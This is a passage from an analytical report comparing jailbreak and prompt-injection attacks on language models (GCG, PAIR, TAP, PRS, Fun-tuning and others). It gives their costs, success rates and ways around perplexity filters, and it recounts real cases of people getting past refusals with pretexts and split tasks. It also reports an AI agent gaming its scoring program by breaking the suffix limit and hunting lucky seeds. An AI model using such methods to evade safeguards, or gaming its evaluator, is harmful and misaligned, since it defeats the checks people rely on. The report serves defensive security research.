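Scoring a whole string this way takes two queries per token. With 18 tokens in an average target string and 32 candidates in each step, 25,000 queries would allow only 21 steps. PAL therefore drops a candidate as soon as the model's reply departs from the target string. This saves queries, but the search still optimizes for one exact opening, which successful jailbreaks often didn't produce. Of the 37 requests for which PAL jailbroke the November version of GPT-3.5, only six produced the target string.

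The same approach works on safety filters that return scores. OpenAI's public moderation service rates text for several kinds of harmful content. Hayase and colleagues used these ratings as the loss, with no surrogate model, and optimised one 20-token suffix on 20 harmful strings. After 2,000 requests, the suffix kept the service from flagging 99.2% of the other 554 strings. About a third of the full set had passed without any suffix. A filter that returned only "allowed" or "blocked" would have given the search much less guidance. Hayase and colleagues also note that a perplexity filter should catch these suffixes.

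### Surrogates trained on the target's replies

An attacker can try to make a surrogate more like a closed model by training it on that model's answers. PAL's results provide little evidence that this helps. Training the surrogate raised success by six percentage points on one version of GPT-3.5 and four on the other, but lowered it by six on Llama-2. Each change is two or three requests out of 50, and the attack also used more queries with the trained surrogate.

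The training did make the surrogate behave more like the target. Their losses usually fell together, whereas without the training the surrogate's loss often rose while the target's fell. The closer match hardly affected success, which makes sense because PAL checks every shortlisted candidate on the target anyway. A better surrogate should matter more to an attacker who can't read the target's probabilities and must rely on transfer alone.

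The evidence on surrogates trained on a target's answers comes from open models and is mixed. Angell and colleagues found that this training improved transfer, but Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama-2 was far easier to break than the original. Neither result shows how well such a surrogate would work against a current commercial model.

An attacker gets a better surrogate without any effort when a closed product is built on published weights. If the company has added only its own instructions and filters, anyone can download the same model and run GCG on it, and then only has to get past the filters. If the company has also fine-tuned the model, the public version is no longer identical, but *One Leak Away* suggests it can still help predict which jailbreaks will work. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret therefore protects the product less than it would if the company had trained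 the model from scratch.

### Training loss as a signal

A fine-tuning interface can also reveal probabilities that the ordinary interface hides. The provider usually reports the loss during training, which measures how unlikely the model found the desired replies. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can submit candidate prompts as training examples, with settings that leave the model almost unchanged, and use the reported losses to choose among them.

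They tested this on Google's Gemini models with 40 prompt injections from an existing benchmark. The attack placed 20 tokens before each injection and 20 after it, and used 90 fine-tuning jobs to optimise these tokens. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Target | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
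| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

Using the training loss raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points on each model. Much of the remaining gain came from trying many versions of each injection and keeping the best, which an attacker could do with text access alone. Loss-guided injections from Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 89% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5% for those from the random search, so the loss signal made little difference on the newer model.

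Google's tests had suggested that optimised injections were less of a threat. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google used 15 million queries and internal access to look for injections that leaked private information, and these succeeded 0% to 9% of the time. The two results are compatible because Google was looking for text that worked across many cases, whereas Labunets and colleagues optimised each injection separately.

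The team told Google about the attack in November 2024. In April 2025 Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer make such small changes or match a reported loss to a single example. Labunets and colleagues warn that such restrictions also make the service less useful to honest customers, who need to control the settings and use the loss to check whether training is working.

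### Suffix generators that need only text

An attacker with no access beyond text can still produce suffixes by training a model to write them. Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, begin with a language model trained on readable suffixes for AdvBench requests, which another model without safety training had written. They then adapt this generator to a particular target:

1. The generator writes a set of suffixes for a request and represents each one as a point in a continuous space.
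2. Bayesian optimisation chooses which suffix to test next, favouring points that look promising or that lie far from any tested so far.
3. The target replies, and a judge model scores the reply on 21 criteria, each from 0 to 2.
4. Further training makes the generator more likely to write suffixes like those that scored well.

The optimisation saves queries by selecting which of the generator's suffixes to test. It maps each point it chooses to the nearest suffix the generator has already written, so new suffixes can come only from the generator.

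Basani and Zhang report that GASP has higher success rates than earlier attacks and generates suffixes faster once it is trained. GASP adds a suffix, as GCG does, but like PAIR it depends on a judge's scores and on what a language model tends to write.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) proposes skipping the search. Its surrogate takes the reply an attacker wants and generates prompts that might have led to it. If 2% of these prompts work on the target, 100 independent samples give about an 87% chance of at least one success. That share depends on how well the surrogate's prompts suit the target, which an attacker can't know for a closed model without trying them.

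### What providers have opened and closed

An attack that needs intermediate access may stop working when a provider changes a single setting. Providers made several such changes between 2023 and April 2025.

| Date | Change | Effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI stopped reporting log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt | Scoring a target string took more queries |
| December 2023 | OpenAI made its GPT models' predicted probabilities available | Random search could use them |
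| March 2024 | OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities | The two-query calculation no longer worked |
| About January 2025 | OpenAI raised the minimum learning rate for fine-tuning | Training loss became harder to exploit |
| April 2025 | Google restricted its fine-tuning settings | Reported losses no longer matched single examples |

The March 2024 change was only a partial fix. It disabled GCQ and PAL as originally designed, but Hayase and colleagues noted in May 2024 that a slower method could still recover the hidden values. It did not affect random search on the first token, because a template could usually bring "Sure" into the reported list without any bias.

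Access also differed between providers and between interfaces from the same provider. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, in early 2024 Anthropic's interface and Google's Gemini interface offered neither log-probabilities nor logit bias, while Google's older PaLM 2 interface offered both. Cohere returned full log-probabilities through one interface and none through another. A claim that a company's models are "black-box" is therefore incomplete without the interface and the date.

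None of these records shows what access an outsider can get in late 2026. A tester has to check each provider's current documentation for log-probabilities, logit bias, prefilling, fine-tuning and visible reasoning. Visible reasoning may show why a prompt failed. Documentation may not be enough, since Labunets and colleagues discovered OpenAI's new minimum learning rate only because it took effect while they were running experiments.

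Removing log-probabilities takes a tool away from honest developers, and Sitawarin and colleagues point out that it would not stop PAIR or TAP. It would mainly protect models that, like Llama-2, resist those attacks but fail under a longer, better-guided search.

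## Which attack succeeds more often for the same budget, and what it costs

PAIR uses thousands of times fewer queries than GCG. Chao and colleagues list 256,000 queries per search for GCG on Vicuna and an average of ten for each successful PAIR search. But GCG's queries run on the attacker's own copy of a model, where nobody else can see them, while PAIR sends up to 90 queries per request to the target, where the provider can log every one.

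Attackers need computation on their own machines, queries that the provider can see, money, and skill. An attacker with plenty of processors and an account that the provider might ban will care most about limiting visible queries. An ordinary laptop can't run GCG on a model of this size, because the search took 72 GB of GPU memory in Chao and colleagues' tests. PAIR needed 366 MB of ordinary memory because the models ran on other companies' servers.

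PAIR took 34 seconds on average to jailbreak Vicuna and cost $0.026 in fees. GCG took 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, which would cost $3.60 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or about 140 times as much as PAIR. An attacker who already owns the GPU would pay much less, and PAIR would cost more against a target with higher fees than Vicuna.

### What a success on GPT-4 costs

Chao and colleagues report 23.7 queries per success for PAIR on GPT-4, but this average leaves out the searches that failed. PAIR failed on 52 of the 100 requests, after up to 90 queries each. If a share s of searches succeed, with an average of q queries each, and every failed search uses its full allowance of B queries, then

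queries per success = q + B × (1 − s) / s

For GPT-4 this gives 23.7 + 90 × 0.52 / 0.48, or about 121. The table applies the same calculation to the other models that PAIR jailbroke at least once.

| Target | Success rate | Queries in a successful search | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
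| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |

When failed attempts are counted, a successful jailbreak takes about 24 times as many queries on Claude Instant as on GPT-4, though that estimate rests on only three successes. The published average leaves out failed attempts, which makes Claude Instant look easier to break than GPT-4.

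An attacker can send GPT-4 far fewer queries by searching on Vicuna and transferring the results. GCG transfers from Vicuna to GPT-4 at a rate of 4%, or one success per 25 queries, but the attacker would get answers to only about two requests in 100.

| Method | Queries to GPT-4 per success | Requests answered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, run on GPT-4 | 121 | 48 |
| PAIR prompts found on Vicuna | 3.7 | 24 |
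| GCG suffixes found on Vicuna | 25 | 2 |

For an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request, the last column matters most. The 100 GCG searches would also take 180 hours of processor time, or about $160 per success on GPT-4 at the assumed rental rate. PAIR prompts from Vicuna used the fewest visible queries, so a careful attacker could try those first and search on GPT-4 only for the requests where they failed.

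### When a reusable suffix pays off

GCG looks better when one suffix serves many requests, because the attacker pays for the search only once. Let C be the cost of finding the suffix, M the number of requests the attacker tries it on, c the cost of each try, and p the transfer rate. The tries cost C + Mc in total and produce about pM successes, so

cost per success = (C/M + c) / p

If a direct attack costs D per success, the suffix breaks even when

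M = C / (pD − c)

Suppose the attacker searches for a universal suffix over 25 requests. At 1.8 hours per request, this takes at most 45 hours, so C is $90 at the assumed rent. If each query to the closed model costs one cent, PAIR costs $1.21 per success on GPT-4, excluding fees for its attacker model and judge.

| Transfer rate | Requests needed to match PAIR's cost |
|---|---|
| 34.5% (the better Vicuna suffix on GPT-4 in 2023) | about 220 |
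| 4% | about 2,300 |
| 2% | about 6,300 |
| Below 0.83% | never |

If a GCG suffix transfers less than 0.83% of the time, trying it costs more per success than PAIR does, even if the suffix itself is free. A low transfer rate also means that most of the attacker's requests fail, however many there are.

The break-even point also depends on the target model. If a model were as hard to jailbreak with PAIR as Claude Instant was, PAIR would cost about $29 per success at one cent per query, and a GCG suffix with a 4% transfer rate would break even after about 78 requests. GCG's advantage here is hypothetical, because none of the GCG suffixes that Chao and colleagues tried on Claude Instant worked.

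Stopping the search early may both lower C and raise p, because Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline in the second half of a run. Someone who copies a published suffix pays nothing for the search, so at a 4% transfer rate and one cent per try, each success would cost 25 cents on average. Boreiko and colleagues doubt that ready-made attacks stay useful for long, since developers are likely to patch them. A patch limits M to the requests the attacker can send before it arrives.

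### Five attacks on ten open models

Dollar prices change, and a count of queries treats a short test of one suffix the same as a long reply from a large model. Boreiko and colleagues instead compared attacks by floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. They used a standard estimate:

FLOPs for one run of a model = 2 × parameters × tokens

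Computing a gradient adds about twice this amount. The total includes every model an attack uses, such as PAIR's attacker model and judge.

One evaluation of a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 tokens of text takes 2.8 × 10¹² FLOPs, so GCG's full 256,000 evaluations would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. PRS, the random search that needs the probability of the reply's first token but no gradients, used a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on Llama-2-7B. That is about a twentieth of GCG's full run, although GCG can also stop early.

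Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks (PRS, GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST) against ten models on 300 HarmBench requests. They gave every model the safety instructions that Meta wrote for Llama-2 and scored the replies with HarmBench's judge. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time from continuations to which the model assigns high probability.

They also tested the attacks with a fluency limit. Their filter uses a table of bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, counted in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The probability of a token after the one before it is

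P(w₂ | w₁) = count of (w₁, w₂) / count of w₁

The filter uses these probabilities to compute perplexity over every stretch of eight tokens and rejects a prompt with an unusually high score. The threshold lets 99.9% of ordinary stretches pass. Because the table doesn't depend on any language model, the same threshold applies to every target.

| Attack | Average success, no limit | Average success, adapted to the limit |
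|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS, which doesn't use gradients, was the best attack on these open models by a wide margin, both in success rate and in computation. It has to read probabilities, so it isn't a text-only attack, and Boreiko and colleagues allowed it up to 100,000 steps. On a closed model each step would be a visible query, so PRS's low compute use would be little help to an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

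With the perplexity filter on, the success rate of unadapted PRS fell to zero on every model, and that of unadapted GCG fell to 3% or less. The adapted versions recovered most of their original success. The adapted GCG limited its candidates to replacement tokens that would pass the filter, while the adapted PRS drew its changes from the 100,000 most common bigrams and rejected any that failed the filter. Unlike Jain and colleagues' 2023 version, this adapted GCG can usually keep its success rate under a perplexity filter, at least a lenient one.

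The choice of attack also changes which models look safe. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B looks more robust than the older Llama-2-7B under GCG, but not under PRS. GCG's success rate was 36% on the older model and 10% on the newer one, while PRS's rose from 82% to 97%. The gap between the attacks was even larger on Llama-3.2-1B, where GCG succeeded on 1% of requests and PRS on 95%.

The researchers measured every attack in FLOPs, but they let each one follow its own stopping rule instead of making them all use the same amount of compute. PAIR ran 20 streams of up to three prompts and stopped as soon as its own judge scored a reply 5. PRS could submit prompts from ten points along its search to the final judge, which gave it several chances to succeed. PAIR might have done better with more streams or a stricter stopping rule, though it would have had to improve enormously to match PRS.

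The cost estimate for PRS also leaves out human work. PRS starts from a template that Andriushchenko and colleagues refined by hand, and Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made prompts hide an attack's true cost. An attacker who can download the template doesn't have to repeat this work, but if developers train their models to refuse it, someone with the necessary skill will have to write another.

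### Whether making attacks more expensive helps

A filter can lower an attack's success rate, raise its cost, or do both. Boreiko and colleagues measured each effect by running PRS on Llama-2-7B with 50 requests.

| Filter | Success rate | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Perplexity computed by Llama-2, in short stretches | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

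The bigram and Llama-2 filters stopped the same share of attacks, but the Llama-2 filter made the attacker use about four and a half times as much computation. The attacker has to run the language model to check each candidate against that filter, whereas a bigram score is a simple lookup.

Boreiko and colleagues consider the extra computation a disadvantage for researchers. A test with a limited budget could make the Llama-2 filter look stronger just because the attack ran out of computation. But Jain and colleagues think a defence may be worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Both can be right, since a developer may welcome that increase for attackers and still give its own testers enough computation to complete their attacks. Needing four and a half times as much computation would hardly stop an attacker who was already willing to rent processors.

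A stricter bigram filter reduces attack success further. With a threshold that 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But even the lenient filter rejected 29% of HarmBench requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. The bigram table came almost entirely from English text, so a company whose customers write in other languages would need a different one.

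### GCG and TAP against AI agents

Hofer and colleagues directly compared GCG and TAP as prompt injection attacks on AI agents. They used 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, covering office work, banking, travel and team messaging. Attackers making single-task injections knew exactly what the user would ask the agent to do, while those making universal injections did not.

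GCG ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, for a total of 204,800 evaluations. TAP used three starting points, wrote three variations of each prompt, kept at most eight prompts per round, and stopped after five rounds. TAP's settings allow about 105 injections per search, not counting repeated tests of the same one. The researchers ran every search four times and tested each resulting injection six times.

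TAP ran with two attacker models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. GCG couldn't run directly on GPT-5, so its results against that model come from transferred injections.

| Target and version | GCG | TAP with GPT-5 | TAP with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single-task | 23.0% | 44.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, universal | 24.1% | 45.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5, single-task | under 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
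| GPT-5, universal | under 1% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG on Qwen3-4B, even though GCG had access to the model's weights. Single-task TAP beat GCG with either GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini as the attacker, but universal TAP needed the stronger model to do so. With GPT-5-mini, it succeeded less than half as often as universal GCG.

TAP also finished sooner. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on an Nvidia H200 processor. A universal attack took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 with GCG. These times are a poor guide to cost because OpenAI's servers did much of TAP's computation, running the attacker and the evaluator for a fee.

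TAP has a low success rate on GPT-5, but the risk is greater when an attacker can try repeatedly. The universal and single-task versions had nearly the same average success rate, but over the four runs the universal version succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for the single-task version. An attacker who can plant several messages and needs only one to work would do better with the universal version.

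TAP needed some human skill. Hofer and colleagues gave the attacker model a catalogue of injection strategies and told it that it was taking part in a defensive security assessment. Without these and other measures against refusals, 37% of the final injections from GPT-5-mini were empty because the model refused the task. The measures cut this to 2%, although refusals written in the correct format rose from 10% to 21%. The attacker model sometimes wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them.

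The evaluator's errors also wasted some of TAP's budget. Only 52% of the injections it marked as successful on Qwen3-4B had worked. Since TAP could stop once an injection scored well, it probably ended some searches too soon. A more accurate evaluator might increase TAP's lead over GCG.

GCG's gradients contributed little on the office and messaging tasks, where a version that picked replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. Gradients had clearly helped when Sitawarin and colleagues made Llama-2 repeat an exact string, so their value seems to depend on the task and the model. Hofer and colleagues think the loss for prompt injection has too many dead ends for a greedy search to work well.

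### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies rank the same kinds of attack in different orders. In the table, the result from Hofer and colleagues is for the single-task version with GPT-5 as the attacker.

| Source | Target | GCG | PAIR or TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 56% | 88% (PAIR) |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 70% | 19% (PAIR) |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Average of ten models | 28% | 13% (PAIR) |
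| Hofer and colleagues | Agents built on Qwen3-4B | 23% | 45% (TAP) |

The two results on Vicuna-13B are the hardest to reconcile, because both teams used PAIR with Mixtral as the attacker. Their choice of judges may explain part of the difference. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard both to stop the search and to score the result, so any reply it misclassified as a jailbreak counted as a success. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral to stop the search and HarmBench's judge to score the result, so a reply that Mixtral misclassified ended the search and counted as a failure.

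The teams also used different requests, and PAIR had up to 90 queries in one study and 60 in the other. Llama-2's safety instructions may have made Vicuna refuse more often, though GCG did better on Vicuna with them than in the earlier study. Neither team changed these conditions one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

The task explains more of the difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection, because an agent can agree to an instruction and still call the wrong tool. GCG optimised the injection to make the agent announce the attacker's action, while TAP's evaluator could see which tools the agent had called. TAP could also rewrite the whole injection in the single-task version, whereas GCG had to leave the attacker's instruction unchanged and could change only the text around it.

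The attacker model also matters. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral against models that were often newer, while TAP got its best results on agents when GPT-5 attacked a model with 4 billion parameters. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the attacker is more capable than its target, which would favour TAP in the second case.

PRS also benefited from its template, while GCG in these comparisons added tokens to a plain request. To compare the two search methods fairly, a test would give both the same template and target. A fair test of what an attacker can achieve would let each method use the best template available, as a real attacker would.

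### How far GCG's score on Llama-2 varies

GCG's results vary widely even on a single model. Zou et al., Chao et al. and Boreiko et al. all ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates per step.

| Source | Requests | Judge | GCG's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix per request | AdvBench | Any reasonable attempt to comply | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues, one universal suffix | AdvBench, new requests | Any reasonable attempt to comply | 84% |
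| Boreiko and colleagues | HarmBench | HarmBench's judge | 36% |
| Chao and colleagues | JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 2% |

Other teams' results fall within this range. Xu and colleagues measured 54%, and Liu and colleagues measured about 20% with a universal suffix on HarmBench requests.

GCG needs about 460,000 evaluations per success on Llama-2 if its success rate is 56%, and 12.8 million if the rate is 2%. An estimate of how many evaluations it needs can therefore be wrong by a factor of 28 if it uses the wrong success rate.

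Llama Guard's missed jailbreaks don't explain the lowest score, 2%. Even if it missed 60.9% of jailbreaks, as in the JailbreakBench test, and made no other errors, the true rate would be about 5%, still far below 56%. The requests may have been harder, and the models may have received different instructions before each request.

Small technical choices could also affect how often an attack succeeds. Boreiko and colleagues found that running models on many prompts at once in a less precise number format could greatly reduce the success of attacks that choose individual tokens. A suffix that barely works can fail when rounding errors change the model's reply. The tokens can also change when a program converts a suffix to text and back. Hofer and colleagues discarded any candidate whose tokens changed in this way, but an attack without such a check may optimise tokens that the target never receives.

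### Whether GCG understates what an attacker with the weights can do

If GCG's settings or search method are poor, its low scores may be weak evidence of how well a model would resist a stronger white-box attack. *Claudini* (2026) tested this by asking AI agents to design better algorithms. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, received the code and results of 33 existing attacks and a program that scored new ones. It wrote a new attack, ran it on a fixed budget, read the result and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds.

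The agent wrote the search algorithm rather than the jailbreaks themselves. Its algorithms still needed the target's weights and gradients, as GCG does.

In one experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request as safe. With 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack, the best earlier method, I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of 40 requests that the agent hadn't seen. The best algorithms from two separate runs reached 75% and 80%. The researchers picked the best version from each run by its score on those same 40 requests, which inflates these two figures somewhat. But 80% means 32 successes against I-GCG's 19, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

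A further test used Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker had to make it output a single harmless word instead of the answer the user wanted. The agents had developed their algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models, which they tried to force to output random tokens. With 10¹⁸ FLOPs per attack, the best of these algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The researchers had automatically tuned the earlier methods' settings, so badly chosen defaults don't explain the difference.

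The random-token task shows how much GCG gains just from better settings. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on five open models and on Llama-2-7B alone, with 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack.

| Method | Average of five models | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, usual settings | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| GCG, tuned settings | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| I-GCG, tuned settings | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| Best agent-designed algorithms | 1.85 | 4.17 and 4.49 |
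| PRS, search method only | 12.33 | 9.82 |

With tuning, ordinary GCG matched untuned TAO-Attack, one of its strongest successors, which averaged 3.26. When a paper compares a new attack with GCG at its usual settings, some of the improvement may therefore come from better settings rather than a better algorithm. *Claudini* recommends that researchers also tune the older attacks before claiming an improvement.

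Llama-2-7B is an exception to the agents' success. The two of their algorithms that tied for the best average did not beat ordinary GCG on that model, and tuned GCG beat them both. Many papers rank attacks on Llama-2 alone, and this result is a reason to be cautious about those rankings. The loss measures how well an algorithm forces a model to output random tokens, so it doesn't convert directly into a jailbreak success rate.

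For this test, the researchers removed PRS's template and ready-made starting suffixes, and replaced its target of a single opening token with a string of ten tokens. The remaining random search did far worse than GCG. This helps explain why PRS won the comparison of ten open models, since its success against safety training seems to come largely from choosing an easier target and starting close to it.

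The agents mostly combined parts of published attacks and adjusted the settings, producing few new ideas. They did much worse when they began with only GCG and access to the internet. After about 95 versions in one run, the agent began to exploit the scoring program. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each attempt from the previous best suffix. These tricks lowered the loss on the request used for tuning but didn't help on new requests.

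The budgets cover each finished attack but not the hundred or so trial runs used to design it. As with a universal suffix, this initial work is spread across everyone who uses the result, and the team has published the algorithms. An agent can also replace some of the expertise once needed to improve a white-box attack.

Results from GCG's usual settings therefore understate what an attacker with the weights can do. The attacker could tune GCG, use one of the newer algorithms, or run PRS, which doesn't need gradients. On the ten models that Boreiko and colleagues tested, switching to PRS would have raised the average success rate from 28% to 89%.

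## What attackers and red teams use, and what a threat model should assume

Companies that run closed models can see some of the attacks on them. Anthropic and Google have published reports on people who misused Claude and Gemini, and most of the methods they describe are ordinary persuasion. The attackers invented a reason for the request, reworded it, split it into pieces or took it to another model.

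### How people got past refusals

In November 2025 Google reported that people had posed as security researchers, or as students in a "capture-the-flag" hacking contest, to get help that Gemini would otherwise have refused. In one case, Gemini refused to help someone find weaknesses in a compromised system. The person then presented the task as a contest exercise, got useful answers, and kept using the pretext for several weeks.

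The operators of a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed the same month also relied on role-play. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted by the security blog mbgsec (2025).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 40 operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, a refusal only delayed the user. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese police work, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks over several sessions.

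Other users switched to a different model. The operators of a platform for biology researchers built a system that automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities and gave up. Its employees turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

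Some operations needed no jailbreak, whether a suffix or PAIR, because their requests did not trigger refusals. A network of dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people, with instructions that read like those of an ordinary role-play service. Nothing inside a single conversation revealed the fraud, so Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

The closest thing to an automated search came from an AI lab that Anthropic doesn't name. The lab sent Claude more than 12,000 queries, each with a different technique for making it reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Like PAIR, this search needed only the model's replies, but it used more than 130 times the 90 queries that Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR for each request. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote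 the queries.

Anthropic also describes prompt injection by criminals. One group planted instructions in the automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations, and the system handed over the access keys it held. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques, adapting them slightly to each target.

### What the absence of suffixes can show

None of Anthropic's written case descriptions mentions an adversarial suffix. This fits the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, and is better evidence than the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied because it concerns chat models. But the omission has several other possible explanations.

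Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse. Even if they were a random sample of 40 with no suffix among them, up to about 7% of all operations could still use suffixes. The descriptions also mostly cover what users did with Claude's help, and many omit how a user got past a refusal.

A larger dataset has the same limitation. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse and sorted 13,873 actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques. They found that 67% of the accounts sought help with malware, but ATT&CK isn't designed to record how someone persuaded a chatbot to help. They also selected accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent all banned accounts.

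Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Suffixes could be missing from the case studies because a filter stopped the gibberish before the user achieved anything worth investigating, or because they worked and went unnoticed.

People who attack a model running on their own computers leave no record with a closed model's provider. Anthropic mentions a surveillance platform in Mali that ran on local models, and a Chinese developer of military targeting software who ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Anthropic could not have seen a GCG attack on any of those local or self-hosted models.

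Google (2026) wrote in February that it had not observed "direct attacks on frontier models" by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and often state-backed hacking groups. But it had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models. "Direct attacks" must mean something narrower than getting past a refusal, since Google had already described people using pretexts to do that. The statement therefore gives little information about suffixes.

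In the reports, pretexts and rewording worked on commercial models in 2025 and 2026, so any test of a closed model should include them. The reports also suggest that attackers turn to less protected models when a model becomes harder to jailbreak this way. Zhipu moved to models with weaker safeguards, and a researcher working on avian influenza used only Claude's least protected models. For many attackers, switching models is easier than learning to compute a suffix, but it won't work if they need something that only the best-protected model can do.

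### What developers and institutes test with

Developers' own testers can use information that no outsider has. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against successive versions of Gemini. One is TAP. Another, which resembles the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, adds random tokens to a prompt injection and keeps those that make the unwanted action more likely, so it needs the model's probabilities. Neither needs gradients, although Google could compute them.

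Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended attacks on text over gradient search. They also say existing automated attacks are slow, need a lot of tuning and routinely do worse than human experts. So some of the people best placed to run GCG on a closed model don't consider it their best tool, though they may underrate newer gradient-based methods such as those in *Claudini*.

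Government testers also look for readable attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, although the time its experts needed to find them had risen sharply for some systems.

Once testers have found a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how much it matters. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores each one on four measures:

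- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it

The scale doesn't measure whether a jailbreak came from gradients or from a conversation, but the method affects the scores. A universal suffix posted online would score high on the last measure, and probably on the third, because anyone can paste it. A suffix that the developer computed from secret weights and kept private would score close to zero on the last measure. That score could jump to the top as soon as someone leaked the suffix, so it is reliable only if the people who know the suffix can be trusted to keep it secret.

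A jailbreak with no score on the first measure gets the lowest grade overall. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest grade. Success rates for GCG and PAIR don't account for this, since they count a harmful answer as a success even if the attacker could have found it with a search engine.

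Anthropic also invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. They presumably attack the model with its safety classifiers running, as a real user would. Testers inside the company can switch the classifiers off to learn what the model does without them.

### How official taxonomies divide access

NIST classifies attackers partly by what they know about the model, as white-box, grey-box or black-box. For generative models, it also lists what an attacker can control. An attacker with query access can send prompts. One with resource control can change documents or web pages that the model will read, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. One with model control can alter the weights, after downloading them or through a fine-tuning interface.

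MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, instead sorts access by the route to the model. An attacker may use an API, use a product that contains the model, influence the physical surroundings that the model's sensors record, or obtain the whole model. A product may add filters and hidden instructions that the API lacks, so a jailbreak can fail on one and work on the other even though both run the same weights.

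Both lists put customers who can read log-probabilities in the same broad class as those who see only text. This is too coarse for choosing a test, because random search on log-probabilities broke models that resisted text-only attacks. Nasr and colleagues avoid this problem by separating black-box access to models that return scores from access to models that return only their final output.

Hofer and colleagues treat access to the model as separate from knowledge of the task, which matters for AI agents. An attacker may have an agent's weights without knowing what its user will ask for, and another may know the exact task but have no access to the model.

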